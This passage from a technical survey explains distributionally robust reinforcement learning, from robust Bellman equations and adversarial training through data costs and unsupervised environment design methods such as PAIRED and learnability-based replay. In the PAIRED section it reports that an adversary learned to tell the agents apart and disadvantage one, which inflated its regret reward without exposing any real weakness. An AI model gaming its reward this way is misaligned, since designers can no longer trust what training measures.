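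Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from earlier work, that computing the worst case over a non-rectangular set can be hard. Take any map of towns and one-way roads, and let an agent that makes no decisions move along the roads, earning 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary chooses the probabilities of the roads, but those of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. The condition on incoming roads makes the set non-rectangular, because it ties the choice at one town to the choices at others. The adversary minimizes the return by keeping the agent away from home as long as possible, and the best it can do is a tour that visits every town exactly once before returning. The return reaches its lowest conceivable value only if such a tour exists, so anyone who could compute the worst case could also tell whether a map has such a tour, which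 is a famously hard problem.

### When the equation misses the best policy

The robust Bellman equation produces a policy that depends only on the current state, but sometimes an agent with memory can guarantee a higher return. Grand-Clément's example amounts to the two-door problem with one door permanently jammed. The robot reaches the doors on every second step and earns 1 each time it picks the working one. Without memory, its best policy is to choose at random every time, which is the policy the equation produces. With $\gamma=0.99$, this guarantees a return of 24.9. A robot that remembers its first attempt picks the working door from then on, which raises the guaranteed return to 49.3.

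This failure depends on whether the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If it is, the adversary can jam the doors at random, each half of the time. The robot then has nothing to learn, and 24.9 is the best guarantee even with memory.

In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) systematically worked out when the equation gives the right answer. They varied what the agent and the adversary can base their choices on (the whole history, the current state and time, or the current state alone), whether the agent may randomize, and what kind of set the adversary chooses from. The equation fails in five of the 36 combinations in their tables. None of those five involves an (s,a)-rectangular set. Wang, Si and colleagues link the failures to the agent's ability to learn about the adversary by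 acting.

Which combination applies depends on the real environment. An adversary that must keep the one kernel it chooses represents a building whose properties are unknown but stable. One that can react to the whole history represents a building with hidden variables, such as maintenance work that the robot cannot observe. A robot that returns to the same building every day wastes information if its policy has no memory. For stable environments, Wang, Si and colleagues propose a policy that first explores and then exploits what it finds, and they prove that it approaches the best guarantee as the effective horizon grows.

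### Adversaries that learn in simulation

A walking robot has a continuous range of positions and speeds, so nobody can list its states and solve for each one. The practical alternative is to train a second learner as the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) did this with five simulated control tasks, including a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary applied forces to chosen points, such as the walker's feet, and its reward was the negative of the agent's. The agent learned for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learned against a fixed agent, and the cycle repeated.

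They reasoned that errors in a simulator act like additional forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion. The objective they had in mind was conditional value at risk, which here is the average return under the worst fraction of possible dynamics. They set the adversary's maximum force instead of that fraction, treating a stronger adversary as equivalent to a smaller and worse fraction.

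They trained 50 policies per task with this method and with the same learning algorithm without an adversary. When they changed the robot's mass or the ground's friction after training, the policies trained against an adversary generally lost less reward. In the unchanged simulator, the best policy trained against an adversary scored higher on two tasks (for example, 5,854 against 5,418 for the walker), about the same on the pole, and slightly lower on the other two.

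These results lack the guarantee that a robust Markov decision process provides. The limit on force defines no radius around the nominal distribution, so nobody knows which kernels the training covers. The adversary also may not have learned to find the worst disturbance, in which case the agent's return against it is higher than its true worst-case return. Kim and Sreenath raise a similar objection to all methods that test a finite number of perturbed simulators, since the worst dynamics may lie between the ones tested.

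Their own method returns to the KL dual. A neural network predicts the right $\eta$ for each state and action, which replaces the search for a harmful disturbance with an estimate of one number. A second component varies physical parameters across a group of simulators and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. They report better results than earlier robust methods under dynamics unlike those in training. (Other researchers let the adversary design entire environments.)

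An adversary can also be too strong. Pinto and colleagues noted that, with enough force, it can always prevent the agent from completing the task. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. The paper proposes scoring the agent by its accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances, so that the adversary gains little from damage that requires large disturbances.

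Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single attack strength is right for a whole task. In their example, an agent can recover from a strong attack in open terrain, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible, and an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. A strong attack near the bridge is useful if there is another route, because it teaches the agent to avoid the bridge. Otherwise, the attack has to be weaker there.

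They therefore limit each attack by what it leaves achievable. For a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an agent that adapts to the attack must still be able to get

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{nominal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where $Q_{\text{nominal}}$ is the best return from that state and action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best return under the strongest attack in the set. For the ramp, with 99 nominally and 94 in the worst case, $\alpha=0.1$ gives 94.5 and the robot takes the lift. With $\alpha=0.3$, the figure is 95.5 and it takes the ramp. In their grid world, ordinary robust value iteration with a large set stayed away from the path to the goal, while a version with $\alpha=0.3$ reached it. In deep reinforcement learning, intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave policies that withstood a wider range of disturbances than training at a fixed or randomly drawn strength.

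However, the method does not specify how to choose the uncertainty set. Schott and colleagues show that if the set is so large that the strongest attack removes all reward everywhere, the limited attacks preserve the original ranking of actions. The agent then learns to recover from disturbances but has no reason to prefer a safer route.

### Choosing the radius

The delivery robot's best choice depends on whether the slip rate can reach the break-even point of 5%, which requires a total variation radius of at least 0.04 or a KL radius of at least about 0.041. Robust training requires a radius but doesn't provide a way to choose it, so the designers need some other basis for choosing between 0.03 and 0.05.

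Designers can use data to set the radius. They estimate the transition probabilities from experience and make the set large enough to contain the true kernel with, say, 95% probability. The policy's return in the real environment is then no lower than its calculated worst-case return with at least 95% probability, because whenever the true kernel is in the set, the real return can't be below the minimum over the set. Grand-Clément includes this guarantee as an exercise.

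If the robot slipped on 10 of 1,000 trips, the true slip rate is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of 1%. A radius of 0.006 would cover that uncertainty, and the robot would take the ramp. But this radius covers only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of trips. If all 1,000 took place in summer, they are no evidence about winter, and recording more summer trips would shrink the radius without reducing the real danger. To cover a change of season, the designers need winter records, measurements from similar buildings or an explicit guess.

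Wang, Si and colleagues warn that a weak adversary overlooks changes the agent will really meet, while an overly strong one prepares it for unrealistic scenarios. Ajay and colleagues found a way to choose the level of robustness after training, in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. An agent trained for a wide range of shifts may adapt slowly, and one trained for a narrow range is brittle. They therefore trained a series of policies on wider and wider uncertainty sets. When the agent meets new tasks, it tries policies from the series, uses the results to estimate which level of robustness fits, and adapts the selected policy to each task. In simulated robotics tasks, this worked under a wide range of shifts.

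Selecting a policy in this way takes experience in the new environment, and the agent has to survive the attempts. A walking robot in a simulator can fall a few times while it learns how far conditions have shifted. For the delivery robot, an unsuitable first choice could lead to a collapsed ramp, so its designers would still have to choose a radius for the first trip.

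## What limits the guarantees of distributionally robust training?

Even with a well-chosen radius, the agent may be unable to learn the robust policy. All of its experience comes from the nominal environment, but its guaranteed return depends on the worst dynamics in the uncertainty set, which may lead it into states it has never visited.

### States that training never reaches

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove that this can make robust learning impossible. Their example has only two states, which for the delivery robot would be upright and fallen. The robot earns 1 for each step it spends upright and 0 for each step on the floor. An episode lasts three steps and starts with the robot upright. In the training environment, an upright robot never falls. A fallen robot would have two ways of getting up,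 one of which works 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the robot does not know which is which.

Suppose the designers choose a total variation set with a radius of 0.1. In the worst case, an upright robot falls with probability 0.1 at each step, and either way of getting up works 10 percentage points less often. The guaranteed return is 2.78 if the robot uses the better method after a fall and 2.72 if it uses the worse one.

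The robot can't close this gap of 0.06. Since it never falls in training, its data look the same whichever method is better. A robot that guesses loses 0.03 per episode on average, which adds up to 30 over 1,000 episodes and 30,000 over a million. This running total is the regret, here the sum over episodes of the gap between the best guaranteed return and that of the policy the robot used. When learning succeeds, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss shrinks toward zero. Lu, Zhong and colleagues build longer episodes out of the same example and show that every algorithm has a regret of order at least

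$$\rho H K,$$

where $\rho$ is the radius, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $K$ the number of episodes. The average loss per episode therefore never shrinks.

This problem is called the curse of support shift: states that were impossible or almost unreachable in training become common in use. A KL set would avoid the difficulty here only because it cannot raise a probability of zero, so its guarantee would not cover falls.

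The problem disappears if the designers have a simulator that can start from any state, which theorists call a generative model. They can start the simulated robot on the floor and try each method ten times, and the better method will succeed more often with more than 99% probability. Most earlier theory of robust learning assumed either such a simulator or a dataset that already covered the relevant states. Designers have neither when they train a real robot in a test hall or use a simulator that always starts from the same position.

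Making falls possible in training does not help much if they remain extremely rare. Lu, Zhong and colleagues consider a fall probability of $2^{-H}$ per step, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With 30 steps, the robot would fall about once in 36 million episodes. The training distribution now has full support and every KL divergence from it is finite, but the robot still has almost no chance to practice getting up.

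### How much more common the worst case makes a state

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio:

$$C_{vr}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q_h^{\pi}(s)}{d_h^{\pi}(s)}.$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ of a training episode, and $q_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the same probability under the worst dynamics for that policy. The supremum is the largest ratio over all policies, steps and states. Without uncertainty about the dynamics, the ratio is 1. The ratio is infinite for the robot that never falls in training. If the robot falls with probability $2^{-30}$, the ratio is about 100 million at a radius of 0.1.

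The ratio matters because the amount of data about a state depends on how often the agent reaches it in training, while how much a mistake there matters depends on how often the agent reaches it in the worst case. He et al. prove an upper bound on the regret of their algorithm, ORBIT, and a lower bound for every algorithm. Both grow in proportion to $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks like $\sqrt{C_{vr}/K}$, so reaching the same accuracy with a ratio 100 times larger takes 100 times as many episodes.

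Learning becomes exponentially hard when the ratio $C_{vr}$ grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He et al. construct problems with $A$ actions in which $C_{vr}=2^{2A}$, so each additional action quadruples the number of episodes needed. With 20 actions, the ratio is about a trillion.

This can happen even if no single transition is rare. Suppose the robot is sliding down a long slope in 30 stages. In training, it has a 50% chance at each stage of regaining its grip, which ends the episode with a reward of 1. At the bottom are two buttons. One gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0, and the robot doesn't know which is which. A chi-square radius of 1, or a KL radius of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, is enough for the adversary to make the robot slide at every stage. The worst case then ends at the bottom, which training reaches once in about a billion episodes. The guaranteed return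 is 0.5 or 0, depending on which button the robot presses, and it has almost certainly never tried either in training.

The slope also bears on a disagreement in the literature. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) argues that rarely visited states are a problem only for total variation sets, and that an agent can learn efficiently from interaction under chi-square and KL sets without special assumptions. Its chi-square bound grows with the fifth power of the episode length $H$. That bound cannot hold in general, because each additional stage of the slope doubles the number of episodes needed, and repeated doubling eventually exceeds any fixed power. The paper's KL bound is compatible with the slope, but it contains a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, or about $7\times10^{86}$ for an episode of ten steps, which makes it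 too large to be of practical use.

He and colleagues also experimented with a small artificial problem in which they could adjust the visitation ratio, $C_{vr}$. As they raised it, the learned policy fell further short of the best one. They then trained policies on one version of Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent has to cross an icy grid without falling into a hole, and tested the final policies on versions with increasingly altered dynamics. ORBIT earned more reward than the corresponding non-robust algorithm in most cases. This comparison varied the size of the disturbance rather than the visitation ratio, so it is evidence that the algorithm works on a small grid, but it does not test the theory.

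Developers generally can't calculate the ratio from their training records, because the states that make it large are the ones that the records lack.

### What a guarantee costs in data

With a generative model, the designers can collect data about any state, and the remaining question is how much they need. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, count the samples required to find a policy whose guaranteed return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and a discount factor $\gamma$, ordinary learning takes on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. Robust learning with a total variation radius $\rho$ takes on the order of

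$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\,\rho\}\;\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is never more than ordinary learning needs. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, it is 50 times less.

Surprisingly, preparing for a whole set of environments can take less data than preparing for one. Shi and colleagues attribute this to guaranteed returns varying less between starting states, which makes them easier to estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the best and worst starting states can be as large as 100 in ordinary learning with $\gamma=0.99$. With a radius of 0.5 it is at most about 2, because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability one half at every step, so the advantage of a good starting state soon disappears.

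The guarantee becomes much weaker as the radius grows. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a state that it never leaves in training, for a total return of 100. If there is also a state with no reward and no exit, the agent's guaranteed return at a radius of 0.5 is 1.98. An error of $\varepsilon=1$ is then 1% of the range of returns in the ordinary problem, but about half the range in the robust one. If the designers want an error of 1% of the range in both, robust learning takes about 50 times *more* data instead of less. At a radius of 1, the uncertainty set contains every possible transition kernel. Lu, Zhong and colleagues point out that learning then takes no samples, because the training environment no longer affects the worst case.

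Chi-square sets increase the amount of data needed for learning even at a fixed $\varepsilon$. Shi and colleagues prove that at a radius $\rho$ of about 1, robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. Their lower bound left gaps at other radii. A newer bound in the monograph by Chen and colleagues shows that a chi-square set never reduces the data needed, and increases it by a factor of about $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ once the radius is larger than $1-\gamma$.

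Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the shapes of the sets. A total variation set keeps nearly the same shape wherever it is centered, so a small error in the estimated nominal distribution causes a similarly small error in the worst case. The shape of a chi-square set depends on its center. With a radius of 1, the adversary can raise a nominal probability of 0.0001 to about 0.0101, and one of 0.0004 to about 0.0204. An error of 0.0003 in the nominal probability thus becomes an error of about 0.0103 in the worst case, about 34 times as large.

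For KL sets, Wang, Bastian and colleagues find that the amount of data robust learning needs depends on $p$, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment. When the radius is small enough compared with both $p$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, robust learning needs about as much data as ordinary learning. At larger radii, the adversary can make a rare transition common, so the designers need enough data to know how rare it is in the nominal environment. With $\gamma=0.99$, a KL radius of 1 and a rarest transition of one in a million, their bounds imply that robust learning needs between about 10,000 and two million times as much data as ordinary learning. An ordinary learner can mostly ignore such a transition unless a very large reward depends on it.

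The choice of measure can therefore determine whether guarding against the same shift reduces the data needed for training or greatly increases it. In the earlier example, winter raised the robot's slip rate from 1% to 10%. The table uses the smallest radius that covers this shift in each measure, for a long task with $\gamma=0.99$ in which a slip is the rarest transition. The figures are rough because they leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

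| Measure | Radius | Samples compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | about 9 times fewer |
| KL divergence | 0.144 | between 17 and 115 times more |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.818 | about 80 times more |

Rare transitions have a similar effect when an agent runs indefinitely and its designers care about its average reward per step. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose sample bound grows with $1/p$ for estimating the best guaranteed average and with $1/p^2$ for finding a policy that nearly achieves it.

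### The worst-path limit

Under a KL set, robust training abruptly turns into planning for the worst possible path when the radius reaches $\ln(1/p)$, which is 4.6 nats for the robot's ramp. A larger radius has no further effect, so raising it from 5 to 50 nats gives the same policy with the same guarantee.

At the limit, the required number of samples falls to the order of $SA/p$ and no longer depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. Wang, Bastian and colleagues explain that the agent only needs to know which outcomes can follow each action, not their exact probabilities. One observation of an outcome is enough. To see a 1% slip at least once with 99% probability, the designers need about 460 trials of the ramp, and for a one-in-a-million transition they need about 4.6 million. If they stop before seeing it, the agent plans as though it could not occur.

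This guarantee, too, is easy to obtain because it requires less information. The resulting policy treats a one-in-a-million accident exactly like a likely one. If every available action could conceivably lead to disaster, all of them have the same guaranteed return, and the agent has no reason to prefer the safer one.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Lu, Zhong and colleagues show that an agent can still learn efficiently from interaction if some state has a value of zero. The simplest case is a fail state, which yields no reward and leads only to fail states. For example, if a fall breaks a robot permanently, the robot doesn't need to have learned how to get up.

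Their more general condition, vanishing minimal value, requires only that the lowest guaranteed return across all states be zero. A state with a guaranteed return of zero need not be a trap. For example, the robot may have a small chance of leaving a room and earning a reward outside, but if the adversary can reduce that chance to zero, the room's guaranteed return is also zero.

Under this condition, the worst case over a total variation set takes a form that the agent can estimate from its training data:

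$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[V]\;=\;(1-\rho)\min_{q\,\le\,p/(1-\rho)}\mathbb{E}_q[V].$$

In this formula, $p$ is the nominal distribution of the next state and $V$ is the guaranteed return from that state. The adversary sends the agent to the worthless state with probability $\rho$, since no other state is worse. It spreads the rest of the probability over states that training does reach, and none of them becomes more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as under $p$. With a radius $\rho$ of 0.1, that limit is about 1.11.

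Lu, Zhong and colleagues then give an algorithm that explores by assuming that actions it has rarely tried may turn out well. It needs about as many samples as the best methods that use a generative model. According to He and colleagues, this solution is specific to total variation. A KL or chi-square adversary cannot send the agent to a fail state that the current action never leads to in training, but it may make another rare, unfavorable state more common, and the agent does need to know how to act there.

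Designers can always add an imaginary fail state to a total variation problem. In the three-step example, this lowers the robot's guaranteed return to 2.71, slightly less than the 2.72 it gets with the worse way of getting up. The learning problem disappears because the new guarantee does not depend on what the robot does after a fall. Over long episodes, the guaranteed return drops by much more. With a radius of 0.1 and rewards of at most 1 per step, it cannot exceed 10, even if an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

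A fail state is realistic when the agent cannot recover from failure, as with a drone that crashes or a game with a single life. It is a poor fit for tasks where recovery is possible and the designers want to ensure that the agent recovers well. The fail state must also be the worst state. A broken robot earns nothing, but a malfunctioning one that keeps damaging the building may be worse, and an adversary would then choose the malfunction.

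Lu, Zhong and colleagues apply their method to inventory control. At the start of each period, a shop with a limited storeroom decides how many units to order, and customers then ask for a random number. If demand exceeds the stock, the shop owes its customers the difference. Once this backlog passes a fixed threshold, the model enters a fail state with the highest possible cost and stays there until the episode ends. The uncertainty set allows for demand that differs from the training records. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the number of stock levels and the largest possible order, and does not depend on how high demand can go.

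The assumption is reasonable if a large backlog means that the shop loses its contract. But many shops would place emergency orders and carry on. The model cannot be used to work out how they should do this, because it treats every backlog beyond the threshold as one state. The set also includes changes that no shift in demand could cause, although demand shifts were the reason for using it. For example, a shop with 100 units in stock and a maximum demand of 20 cannot run out in one period, but a total variation set over stock levels lets the adversary move it straight to the fail state. The guarantee is therefore safe but lower than necessary.

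The alternative to a fail state is a dataset with good coverage. Shi and colleagues study datasets that include every action in every state, and show that the number of records needed then depends on how often the rarest combination of state and action appears. If 400 combinations appear equally often, the designers need about as many records as they would samples from a generative model. If one combination makes up only a millionth of the records, the factor of 400 in the bound on that number becomes a million.

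Good coverage is plausible when the records come from human operators or from earlier, clumsier robots that often fell and had to get up. Years of records from a robot that never fell do not provide it. Designers can also create coverage by starting some training episodes with the robot on the floor, but this works only for situations they have thought of and can safely recreate.

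## Which environments should an agent be trained on?

Designers who train an agent in simulation can vary the floor plan, the friction of every surface and the objects in the way, as well as the agent's starting position. The wider the range of training environments, the fewer conditions the agent will meet in use that fall outside that range. But a simulator can produce far more environments than an agent has time to practice in, so designers need a rule for choosing among them.

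Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designers specify only which features may vary, and a program picks the training environments. Researchers call one complete setting of those features a level. The design space is the set of all levels the program can produce.

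### Three rules applied to three buildings

Domain randomization draws levels at random from ranges that designers set by hand, usually with equal weights. A worst-case adversary picks the levels on which the agent's return is lowest. Regret-based design picks the levels with the highest regret, the gap between the best return attainable on a level and the agent's return on it. Dennis and colleagues matched these methods to three older rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown, which they credit to Laplace, Wald and Savage.

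Suppose the delivery robot can train in three buildings. Policy 1 always rushes along the shortest route, while policy 2 moves carefully. In the third building, a locked door blocks the only way to the destination, so no policy can earn any reward.

| | Tidy office | Cluttered office | Locked building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable return | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Return of policy 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Return of policy 2 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
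| Regret of policy 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Regret of policy 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the designers give the buildings weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, policy 1 has the better average, 8.2 against 6.2. With equal weights, policy 2 is ahead, 4.33 to 4.0. Policy 1 is the better choice only if tidy offices are more than 4/3 as common as cluttered ones, and in domain randomization that ratio depends on the ranges the designers happen to set.

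The two policies have the same worst-case return, because both earn 0 in the locked building. An adversary that minimizes return would send the robot there in every episode, and the robot would learn nothing. Regret in the locked building is 0, because no policy can earn more there, so the building doesn't affect worst-case regret. Policy 2 is better by this measure, with a worst-case regret of 3 compared with 6 for policy 1.

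If the weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 are the true frequencies, an owner who picks policy 2 for this protection gives up two points per episode on average. The comparison also depends on how the designers scale rewards in different buildings. If they doubled every reward in the tidy office, policy 2's regret there would rise to 6 and the two policies would tie.

### PAIRED's three learners

To calculate regret, a program needs the best attainable return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a protagonist (the agent that the designers want to use), an antagonist and a level generator, and repeats four steps:

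1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments, it placed the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on that level.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

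On an impossible level, both agents fail, so the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward. If faster solutions earn more reward, the antagonist scores highest on easy levels, so the generator gets the most reward from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the generator has to build a harder one. Training therefore becomes more difficult over time without a hand-written schedule.

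Dennis and colleagues trained agents on small grids, where each agent saw only its immediate surroundings, and then tested them on mazes designed by a person. In a maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of 50 trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a worst-case adversary and 0% for those trained with domain randomization. In another maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Walls scattered at random almost never form long corridors, so agents trained with domain randomization had little practice with them. PAIRED did much better than the alternatives of 2020, but its agents were hardly robust to mazes, since they failed most trials in both.

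PAIRED was also tested on a version of Pinto and colleagues' one-legged hopper experiment in which an adversary twists the hopper's joints. Once the limit on the adversary's strength had risen to match the agent's, the worst-case adversary drove the agent's return to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary left the task feasible, and agents trained with it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

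The regret estimate is fair only if both agents face the same conditions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that a PAIRED adversary seemed to learn to tell the two agents apart. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which raised the estimated regret without revealing any real weakness in the protagonist.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED yields a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium. None of the three learners must be able to gain by changing its own behavior, and the generator and antagonist must not be able to gain by changing theirs together. The protagonist's policy then satisfies

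$$\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi'}\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\big[U_\theta(\pi^{*}_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi')\big],$$

where $\Theta$ is the design space, $U_\theta(\pi')$ is the expected return of policy $\pi'$ on level $\theta$, and $\pi^{*}_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes up the same objective as a remedy for agents that learn the wrong goal.)

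If the delivery robot can only use the two policies in the table or choose between them at random, then at equilibrium the generator picks the tidy office with probability 4/7, the cluttered one with probability 3/7, and never picks the locked building. The robot uses policy 1 with probability 1/7. Its average regret is about 2.6 in both offices, which is lower than the worst-case regret of either policy alone.

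The guarantee is stronger when every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy then succeeds on every level where success is possible, if some single policy can do so and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences in reward within either class.

Both results apply only to environments within the design space. A generator that can only place walls will never produce a wet floor, so low regret on every arrangement of walls does not show that an agent can avoid slipping. For many tasks, designers cannot even write down a suitable space. For example, no short list of numbers describes every mug that a robot arm might have to pick up.

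*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) starts from a collection of example environments instead. A neural network compresses each example into a few numbers. A program then adjusts those numbers in the direction that raises the policy's predicted cost, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and turns the result into a new mug or background image. This is distributionally robust training with another measure, the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. If three groups of objects have lengths spread evenly over 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 meters, the total variation distance between any two groups is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is 1 between neighboring groups and 2 between the first and the last, so an uncertainty set can include slightly longer objects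 than any in training without including every conceivable object. In grasping tests with a real robot, policies trained this way did better than those trained with domain randomization.

The other condition, that training reaches an equilibrium, is hard to meet. According to *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), the learning problem keeps changing because the choice of levels affects what the agent learns, and the agent's behavior affects which levels are chosen next. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED is unlikely to converge when neural networks represent both sides. They replace the generator with an adversary that assigns probabilities to a fixed, finite list of levels and earns a bonus for spreading probability across them. They prove that, with suitable learning rates, training then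 finds a policy that small adjustments can hardly improve. A very different policy might still be better, and the version they use in experiments doesn't meet all the conditions of the proof.

### Replaying and editing hard levels

Prioritized level replay, introduced in 2021, needs neither an antagonist nor a trained generator. The program creates random levels, runs the agent on them and scores each one with a measure meant to approximate regret. It stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. It alternates between testing the agent on new random levels and training it on stored ones, favoring those with high scores or that the agent has not played recently. In the "robust" variant, the agent trains only on stored levels, and new random levels are used only as candidates for the buffer.

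ACCEL (2022) adds an editing step. It randomly edits high-scoring levels, scores the results and keeps the hard ones, so a simple maze can develop into a difficult one through many small edits. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that replay methods have generally done better than trained generators. A generator makes dozens of decisions before it receives a single score for the finished level, so it has difficulty learning which decisions mattered.

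In games, a level's difficulty depends partly on the opponent. The hardest combination may include neither the opponent nor the level that is hardest on average, so an algorithm that chooses them separately can miss it. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, therefore keeps a population of opponents, each with its own buffer of high-regret levels. Samvelyan also used regret to examine agents that were already trained. A search program divided a simulated football field into 160 cells by ball position, repeatedly edited game situations in each cell, and kept those in which a strong trained team did worst relative to a reference policy.

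### Scores that do not measure regret

Without an antagonist, the program has to estimate regret from the agent's own records. One common score is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the return it currently predicts. Another is the average amount by which the agent's results exceed its predictions, counting only the steps where they do.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both scores in *No Regrets*, using a simulated navigation task where a robot senses obstacles with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The first score rose slightly with the success rate. The second was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but it varied so widely that it also selected many levels the agent had already mastered. With either score, the agent spent training time on levels where it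 had little left to learn.

They proposed a simpler score called learnability,

$$p\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, for levels that the agent solves half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and to zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. With the default settings, their algorithm tests 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, trains for 50 updates on an equal mix of these and new random levels, and then tests again.

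To measure robustness, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those levels again so that bad luck in the first run would not lower its score. In the navigation task, the methods performed about equally well on average over all levels. On their worst levels, agents trained for learnability succeeded more often than those trained with domain randomization, replay or editing. An agent trained with exact regret did about as well as the learnability agents, but only when the researchers removed unsolvable levels by hand. This was necessary because they calculated exact regret as the failure rate, which is 100% on an unsolvable level.

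Each round of testing takes up to ten million simulated steps (5,000 levels times 2,000 steps), which is practical only if the simulator is very fast. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) addresses the case where such steps are scarce. The program that chooses levels assesses the agent by its behavior on a set of evaluation levels, and can learn from synthetic data produced by a generative model.

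### When the largest regret cannot shrink

Training an agent on the environments where its regret is highest can fail even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes an example with two kinds of maze. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. It earns 1 if it guesses right and −1 if it guesses wrong, so its average is 0 at best and its regret is 1. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so regret there can't exceed 0.9. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore keeps picking T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them, and the agent gets almost no practice in ordinary mazes.

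The resulting policy still satisfies the guarantee. In another experiment, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. On the rest it can't, and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger, so the best it can do is guess, with a regret of about 19.7. On levels that show the answer, even an agent that always pulled a wrong lever would have a regret of only 2, well within that bound. Robust replay with exact regret produced a policy that chose effectively at random even when the answer was visible.

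ReMiDi solves the problem in stages. After the first minimax-regret solution, it holds the agent's behavior fixed in every situation that can arise on the levels chosen so far. It then looks for the highest regret among the levels that the agent can tell apart from those already chosen, and repeats. With the levers, the agent learned to use the answer whenever it was visible. In a simulated walking task where some levels required a blind guess, ReMiDi's two-legged walker scored 344 on undisturbed ground, compared with 126 for robust replay.

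Beukman and colleagues built these experiments to show the failure. They acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often do well on every level. Using ReMiDi also requires knowing which levels the agent can tell apart. This was easy to calculate in their small examples but would be difficult in a realistic simulator.

### Regret or learnability?

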